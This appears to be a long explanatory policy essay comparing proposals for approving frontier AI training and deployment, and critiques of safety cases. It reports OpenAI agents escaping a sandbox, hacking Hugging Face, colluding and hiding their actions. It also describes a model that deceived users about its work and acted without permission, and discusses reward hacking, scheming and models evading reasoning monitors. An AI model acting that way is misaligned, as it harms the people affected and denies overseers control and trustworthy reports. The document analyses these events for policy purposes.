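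Another proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is an unsigned American policy outline. It is modelled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for pathogen laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review the safeguards as the companies build the models.

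The outline is closer to American reactor regulation than to a British safety case, since the government would choose the safeguards and examiners would check that the company had them. The outline does not explicitly give examiners the power to stop a training run. It is stricter about military AI, which would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. A contractor that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

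In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have independent auditors verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Senate negotiators had discussed a lighter arrangement in September. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model. Under this arrangement, a developer would have to justify its precautions when asked, but would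 not necessarily have to wait for the secretary's answer before going ahead.

### Anthropic's framework, bill and essay

Anthropic made three proposals in six months, and they differ on who must prove what. Its June framework covers developers that pass the training threshold and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, they would publish a report on the risk remaining after their safeguards. An outside evaluator would review the report and publish any disagreement.

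These reports would resemble safety cases in that someone with only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the risk as someone with all of the company's information. They would cover models the company uses internally if those are substantially riskier than the ones it serves to customers. But Anthropic framed the enforcement options around deployment and did not propose requiring consent before training.

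One of several options Anthropic offered for blocking a model would let an agency bar a company from deploying further models if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional limit, "cabined discretion", would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. An ONR inspector can refuse consent because the company's argument is unconvincing, but under this limit an agency official who found the same argument weak could not act without one of the listed grounds.

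In October, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

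Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns future risk, so the government could act before harm on that scale occurred, but it would need evidence that the harm was imminent. Evidence from early in a training run could rarely meet that test, even if it was worrying enough for a regulator to withhold consent.

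Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then went much further in an essay published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams (2026), he proposed that companies be required to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Models would also undergo independent safety tests, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. Evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access". Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The National reports that he wanted the delay to give researchers more time to test safety and improve security.

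Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agreed with many of these ideas but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that in October he had called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. By November he argued that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of what the essay described. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft kept the framework's testing and outside evaluation, but it made court action the only way to stop a model and added a requirement of imminent harm. Amodei has said that advocating for the measures in his essay will be one of his top priorities. Congress can test Bullock's prediction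 by introducing a bill that contains them.

### Approval, intervention and a lawsuit

Someone has to produce evidence under every one of these proposals. They differ on what happens if that evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Stage | Who must show what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK committee | Training, testing, deployment and service | Developers of high-risk systems substantiate their safety claims | A new regulator, within limits that ministers set |
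| California panel | Training through deployment | Companies show independent verifiers that they meet state standards | The state, which can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Australian government | All stages of development and deployment | Companies meet six duties | A new regulator, with details undecided |
| Nuclear-style hazard framework | While companies build models, with extra checks before military use | Companies show that safeguards match the hazard level | Agencies set the levels and federal examiners check compliance |
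| Anthropic, June | Mainly deployment, with reports on riskier internal models | Developers report on risk, and an agency identifies a listed violation | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
| Anthropic, October | Release or use | The government shows imminent, large-scale harm | A federal judge |
| Amodei, November | Training, internal use and release | Developers assess risk and pass independent tests | The government, which can block unsafe models |

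Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants its engineers to use it. In 1,000 test runs, the model tried to reach the open internet three times, and nobody can explain why. The company thinks the behaviour is harmless. Its outside evaluator has had enough time and access but finds the evidence inconclusive.

Under a British nuclear-style consent rule, the company could not run the model until it explained the three attempts or showed that its containment made them harmless. The regulator the UK committee wants could reach the same result by delaying deployment. Under Amodei's proposal, the company would have assessed the risk before training and again before internal use. The government could block the model if it judged the model unsafe, but the law would still have to specify whether an inconclusive test counts as a failure.

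In California, verifiers would compare the model with the state's standards. The emergency power would probably not apply, since nothing has escaped and the company has not refused to contain anything. Under Anthropic's June framework with cabined discretion, the agency would have no violation to cite, because the reports are complete and nobody has found a significant risk. Under the October draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that three unexplained attempts meant imminent harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The department would almost certainly lose, and the engineers could start using the model.

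### Cost and delay

Opponents argue that requiring approval would slow useful technology and burden its developers. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* raises concerns about prescriptive mandates and prefers NIST's usual approach of writing voluntary guidance with industry and revising it continually. It adds that differing national standards raise compliance costs. President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

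The objection to prescriptive rules applies more strongly to the hazard framework than to a safety case, which lets the company choose its methods. But goal-setting rules can also become burdensome, and the British taskforce criticised the length and complexity of nuclear safety cases. In June, Anthropic proposed limiting the burden by applying the obligations only to very large developers. This would spare most start-ups but would not reduce delays to the most capable models.

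The delay worth accepting depends on how much harm a review could prevent. Suppose a review holds up a model for 60 days, and each day costs society $50 million in lost benefits, for a total of $3 billion. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review is worth its cost if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing one. If the worst plausible harm is $1 billion, the review costs more than it could save. Much of the dispute over permissioning is therefore about how bad the worst outcome could be and whether reviewers would spot the danger.

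Supporters also point out that companies already face delays without clear rules. In June, Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines. The government had also used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI had spent two weeks on a restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. De Mooy wants published thresholds and time limits, so that companies know in advance when a review applies and how long it will take. That would make delays more predictable, though not necessarily shorter. But if a company may proceed without an answer once the time limit expires, the burden of proof moves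 back to the government.

The UK committee argues that safety rules would help the economy, because people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It calculates from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure covers the whole possible gain from AI, not just the part that depends on regulation, so it can't show whether an approval system would pay for itself. Amodei argues for combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and better security for model weights, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead over China.

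Many voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. However, voters answering a poll question don't see how much development would slow, and supporting safety rules in general does not mean supporting a licence. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 seats in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

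Another objection, from a columnist in Semafor's *View*, is that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe. Aviation took decades to become safe, and its regulators learned from crashes. Supporters of permissioning reply that a developer that can't show its model is safe shouldn't get permission. But Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. A regulator that held to that standard might have to refuse every such model, and would come under heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warn that Amodei's plan could let companies continue dangerous work with government approval.

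## The view that developers should write and judge their own cases for now

If nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of a very capable model, a regulator may be no better at judging a safety case than the company that wrote it. Some people conclude that developers should both write the cases and decide whether they pass, at least until the methods improve. The Trump administration comes closest to this view, because it wants companies to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic work this way in practice, since no American law makes them wait for approval before a training run. But Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

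OpenAI's proposals stop short of requiring developers to get permission. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a policy proposal in which the company calls for international standards and counts state laws and a federal framework among the useful tools. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI added that these standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. InfoCom reports that when OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability thresholds in November, they did not specify how anyone would enforce them.

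### The case for leaving judgment with developers

Judging a training run means judging the software around the model, which few people outside the company know well. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for cutting off research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company put the cut-off in the inference layer, the shared software through which every job gets its output from a model, because the jobs' own code is spread across the company and changes frequently. An official who didn't know this could easily have required a stop button in every job, which would have looked strict but put the protection in the code where it was most likely to break.

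Early rules can also preserve weak methods. Before July, a regulator might reasonably have based a rule on sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where developers test models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

A well-meant rule could even make models more dangerous. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for warning signs. If a law required developers to penalise any sign of bad intent in that text, a model could learn to act on that intent without writing it down, and monitors would have nothing to find. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends the opposite, with guidelines that would keep the automated graders that score a model from seeing its reasoning.

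These examples count against prescriptive rules, but a goal-setting law would not specify either method. Someone who also objects to a goal-setting law has to argue that a regulator can't yet tell a good safety case from a bad one. There is some support for this. The nuclear industry had been writing safety cases for 27 years when offshore operators had to start in 1992, while researchers have worked seriously on safety cases for frontier models for about two years.

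Practice would then have to come before formal rules. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it is not seeking to mandate requirements. This describes the institute's own role, though, and does not rule out the separate regulator that British MPs want.

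"For now" has no obvious end. Each new model has new abilities, so a company could say every year that the methods are still too immature for outside judgment. Companies also have less reason to finish developing the methods if doing so would bring in a regulator. To be temporary, the arrangement would need an end date or a test of when the methods are good enough.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's objection to binding rules depends less on the state of the science. When the White House announced its new policy in September, the vice president praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On this view, America could lose its lead over other countries if it regulates, and companies already have their own reasons to build products that customers trust.

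On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
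- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It establishes no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both keep their promise while working to very different standards.

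The outside auditor's task is also narrower than judging a safety case. According to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A safety case must also show that the controls are sufficient. For example, an auditor could confirm that a train's brakes all work as designed even though they are too small for the train's weight.

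The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. The administration has moved away from codification for now. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the Accord with Trump's June order for voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

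Voluntary promises can still change what companies do. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, it cited its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The incidents behind OpenAI's safety cases

The Accord did not prompt OpenAI to start writing safety cases. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Over the summer they also hacked other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

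OpenAI paused some of its training in August, partly because of the July incident. Help Net Security reports that the other reason was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the lower High level, but requires them during development too for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had to justify the training itself, and it kept many Astra jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

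On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases eight days after the incident.

The company also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in that pause. thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model, so it will have to show that further training removes these behaviors.

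Much of OpenAI's response depends on detecting problems quickly. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring system first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine that model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record before a person decides what to do. OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system and reported an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, it reported an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

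All of these figures come from OpenAI. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because the company had studied the July attack before it expanded the system. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody staged the incident, but it came after the model had reached the internet.

OpenAI's targets allow more time than it reported taking in September. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. Control Room can then take a further 35 seconds to stop the model's output, so the model could act for an hour even if everyone met their targets. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which would give a company under pressure to cut costs a reason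 to do less of it.

### What the training guidelines require

OpenAI wants documentation for each frontier run that would ideally amount to a safety case, but it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

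The document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. The main worry here is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. For example, a model asked to repair a program might delete the test that the program fails. If the grader rewards this, the run teaches the model to cheat. Under OpenAI's guidelines, people and AI agents review the training tasks for flaws, and developers adjust the graders to penalise cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds that can block a run.

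To contain the model, developers have to secure the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. They attack these defences themselves, using partly trained versions of the frontier model, and fix the weaknesses they find. They also test every service the model could reach during training. They keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter, which protects the evidence from both models and careless employees.

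The monitoring system needs high recall, meaning it must catch a large share of the misbehaviour that occurs. High recall usually brings more false alarms, and a team that gets too many may start to ignore alerts. To address this, OpenAI automatically pauses the affected run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline.

The organisational rules are meant to keep the training team from approving its own work. The guidelines call for someone outside the team to look for holes in the case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, to which the team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and IT之家 adds that this would count in their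 performance reviews.

Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case. For example, if the case for three runs assumes that a shared server is secure and an engineer finds a security flaw in it, all three runs would have to stop, even if no model had misbehaved. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to write training data or grade other models, so they can remove its influence.

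After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing parts of the training or sampling the model's behaviour again. Staff get regular updates and can ask for the original records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings and planned improvements once the investigation ends.

Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the list would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but he doubts that it would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held at only one level of management. He wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when safeguards block them. A company that counted only successful attempts could think a model was well behaved when it was only well contained, and discover the mistake after giving it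 more access.

### OpenAI's review from research to release

On 18 November OpenAI extended its reviews beyond training. It now divides a model's development and use into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

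During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes with no live internet access. It looks for weaknesses in the sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and may connect it to the internet, their messages and the company's code. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. External deployment makes the model available more widely.

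These reviews resemble the hold points at a nuclear site, except that OpenAI both sets them and decides when to pass them. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may review the decision, and the board committee may oversee it.

Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room checks whether a job is authorised each time the job requests output, and if Control Room fails, it blocks every request. This is stronger than a written policy that a busy researcher might forget. However, Control Room can only confirm that someone approved a case, so a weak case would pass if it had been approved.

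### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to hold itself to a stricter commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that others had also set conditions for halting development.

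Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace. The new policy relies on roadmaps of planned safeguards and on regular risk reports. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did when it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

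OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a more limited allowance for competition. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

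The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case". The company reviews one before it launches a model that has reached a critical capability level, at which the model could cause severe harm without safeguards. That version extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Internal councils make the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a rule that bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council must approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

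So both companies had a form of safety case before OpenAI published its training guidelines. The same comparison quotes a 2025 Anthropic requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In September, OpenAI added a detailed procedure for individual training runs, with a written dissent and named people who can stop the work.

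### When the author also decides

Companies do sometimes hold back their own models. Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because a model that misleads users and ignores their limits is also a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that decision part of the normal course of business. The September pause is stronger evidence, because stopping work on its most capable models put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, which it later cited as a reason for common standards, A News reports.

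Events in the months before July are evidence against this view. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and recognises a need to move faster on security.

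Under the September guidelines, a dissenter could have put the same warning in writing, and the training team would have had to answer it. That is an improvement, because executives could no longer dismiss the warning without a record. But the team could still answer that the schedule mattered more, and the run would go ahead unless one of the senior leaders vetoed it.

Even honest and well-informed leaders may accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a training run has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and a delay would remove the danger but cost the company $100 million. The expected damage is $400 million, so waiting is clearly worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay for only $1 billion of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, and going ahead looks like the better choice for the company.

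An internal dissenter also depends on the company for a job. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

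The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. KJZZ reports that the three also warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A dissent is useful only if its author is willing to say that a valuable training run should stop. Someone who suspects that saying so could end their career may write a milder dissent, and the leaders reading it would not know what the author had left out.

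British nuclear operators also judge much of their own work, but they have to tell ONR when they intend to reject their safety committee's advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from the board committee. A duty to report such rejections to a public body would leave the decision with the company and take little time. Regulators would also learn how often commercial pressure leads companies to reject safety advice, which they would need to know before deciding whether to judge safety cases themselves.

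David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and criticised it in The Atlantic in October. He argued that its "sprints from one launch to the next" left too little room for care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He thinks specific rules or new laws won't be enough without a change of culture. If he is right, giving the veto to a regulator would solve only part of the problem, because its officials would still rely on documents that developers' staff wrote in a hurry.

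## The view that written safety cases mislead the people who rely on them

A safety case could mislead its readers even if the company took all the time it needed to write it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, thinks arguing for safety distorts the judgement of the people who do it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expects AI companies to write weak cases and carry on with their plans anyway. Feakins and colleagues want developers to write safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the term and left out most of the method.

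### Leveson and confirmation bias

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her central objection is that making such an argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe may, without meaning to deceive anyone, choose tests it is likely to pass and read doubtful results favourably.

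Someone defending the chat monitor that cut off 97 of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon could report the 97% and move on to the next claim. Someone seeking that help, given the same results, would ask what stops a banned user from opening a new account.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* includes Leveson's description of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that the system is safe but do little to make it so. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likens her criticisms to those in the official report on the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email thread among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators also adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries.

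Leveson would have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. People and software send commands to a system according to their picture of what it is doing, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four kinds of hazardous command. For Control Room, OpenAI's system for cutting off research jobs, an analyst might imagine these:

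- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. The monitor mistakes the agents' messages for routine work, so nobody stops the job.
- Someone gives an unsafe command. The cut-off also silences the models that were watching a program the agents had already started.
- A command comes too early or too late. Staff meet all of OpenAI's targets, but the agents still have about an hour to act.
- A command ends too soon or goes on too long. Staff restart the job before anyone has found the weakness the agents used.

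Each possibility gives the designers a requirement, such as keeping the monitors running when everything else stops. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson says the aim is to enforce limits on the behaviour of the whole system, whereas older methods try to make each part more reliable. Engineers can begin this work before they have a detailed design. That matters to Leveson because, as she wrote in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she thinks safety work usually starts too late and concentrates on compliance. Leveson and Thomas add in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that testing and checking complex software after it is built can't provide as much assurance as safety requires.

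Even after engineers have used hazard analysis to fix what they can, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and argue for that decision.

Prescriptive standards have the same problem. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that the committee behind a standard must presumably discuss why its required evidence would make a system safe, but generally doesn't write that reasoning down. A company that follows the standard therefore relies on an unwritten safety case. Standards also work best when the systems they cover are alike. The American nuclear submarines that Leveson used as a comparison have a single operator and only a few designs. There are also few frontier AI developers, but each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

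### Whether a regulator can correct the bias

Several defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call it a credible criticism, although they reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that suggests it may be impossible to write a case free of the bias.

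Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms at HSE after Piper Alpha and later became a consultant to oil and gas companies, thinks the solution is a good regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases rigorously to counter confirmation bias, and that Leveson paid too little attention to their role. He adds that it is no easier to prove that following a set of rules will make a platform safe than to prove that a safety case will.

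Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, doubted that confirmation bias was a serious problem. He asked why, if it is so powerful, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he says some companies present the same case for the same equipment in civil aviation and under safety-case rules, and that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors. He did see biases that came from standards, such as one that lets a company reuse software that is "proven in use" under requirements he considers weak.

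Ladkin's comparison suggests that safety cases are no worse than other certification, but assessors in both systems could share the same bias. These engineers also rely mainly on professional experience. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost.

Wilkinson's remedy is not yet available for AI. An offshore company knows that HSE inspectors will challenge its safety case and can refuse it, while OpenAI's reviewers work for the company whose model they judge. Leveson's criticism therefore applies more strongly to OpenAI's training cases than to those for North Sea platforms, unless OpenAI finds another way to have someone argue against its cases.

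### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues begin by noting that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to other dangerous industries that use them. This justification holds only if the researchers also adopt the techniques that made safety cases useful in those industries. Otherwise we can learn nothing about AI from the nuclear and aviation record, and the researchers should describe their work as presenting evidence at deployment.

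The reviewed AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model on the grounds that its developer tested it and couldn't find a serious problem. Safety cases in engineering also record decisions made from design to retirement. For instance, an AI developer might consider whether a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning before deciding to build the model. By the time testers examine the finished model, changing the architecture would mean starting again.

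One of their examples is the cyberattack template, which has no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking tasks. An argument would have to explain why those tasks represent the attacks that matter, why the testers got the model's best performance, and why nobody will make it much more capable with better tools. Without these steps, a reader can't tell which assumption to challenge. The gap would be easy to fix in a template, but a company that copied the template might never notice it.

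Feakins and colleagues' other examples concern what researchers think a safety case is for. They criticise a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation becomes more important as models become more powerful and harder to understand. They also object to a paper in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues took a British military standard to mean that testing can stop once a company has one compelling safety case. Military engineers, however, keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. None of the AI safety case research that Feakins and colleagues list had gone through formal peer review.

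Their own illustration starts with the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which they divide into two hazardous events. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The second involves the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument sets goals for controls during development, during deployment and afterwards, and supports each goal with evidence. The controls on weapons knowledge could include filtering the training data first and then training the model to refuse. The diagram also marks where the writer should state their confidence in a claim and where a goal still needs work.

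For scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Training a model to reason about safety rules reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Feakins and colleagues would record the remaining scheming as residual risk for someone to accept or refuse. At a rate of 1%, a model given a million tasks like those in the tests would scheme about 10,000 times. A developer would have to explain why its other controls make that acceptable, and why it believes that a model good at deception didn't behave better just because it recognised the tests. The illustration shows where these arguments belong in a safety case but doesn't provide them.

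Security makes the comparison with engineering harder. Feakins and colleagues say the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, because safety and security have usually been separate fields. A hacker can study a monitor to learn how to evade it, and a capable model might do the same, whereas cracks in an aircraft engine form regardless of the inspection schedule. Methods developed for engines may therefore need more changes than Feakins and colleagues suggest.

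Their complaint about timing also applies less to current practice than to the research they reviewed. OpenAI's September guidelines apply before a model is finished, but they don't cover pretraining, so a developer can still choose the data and architecture before anyone has written a safety case.

### Greenblatt on pressure and incentives

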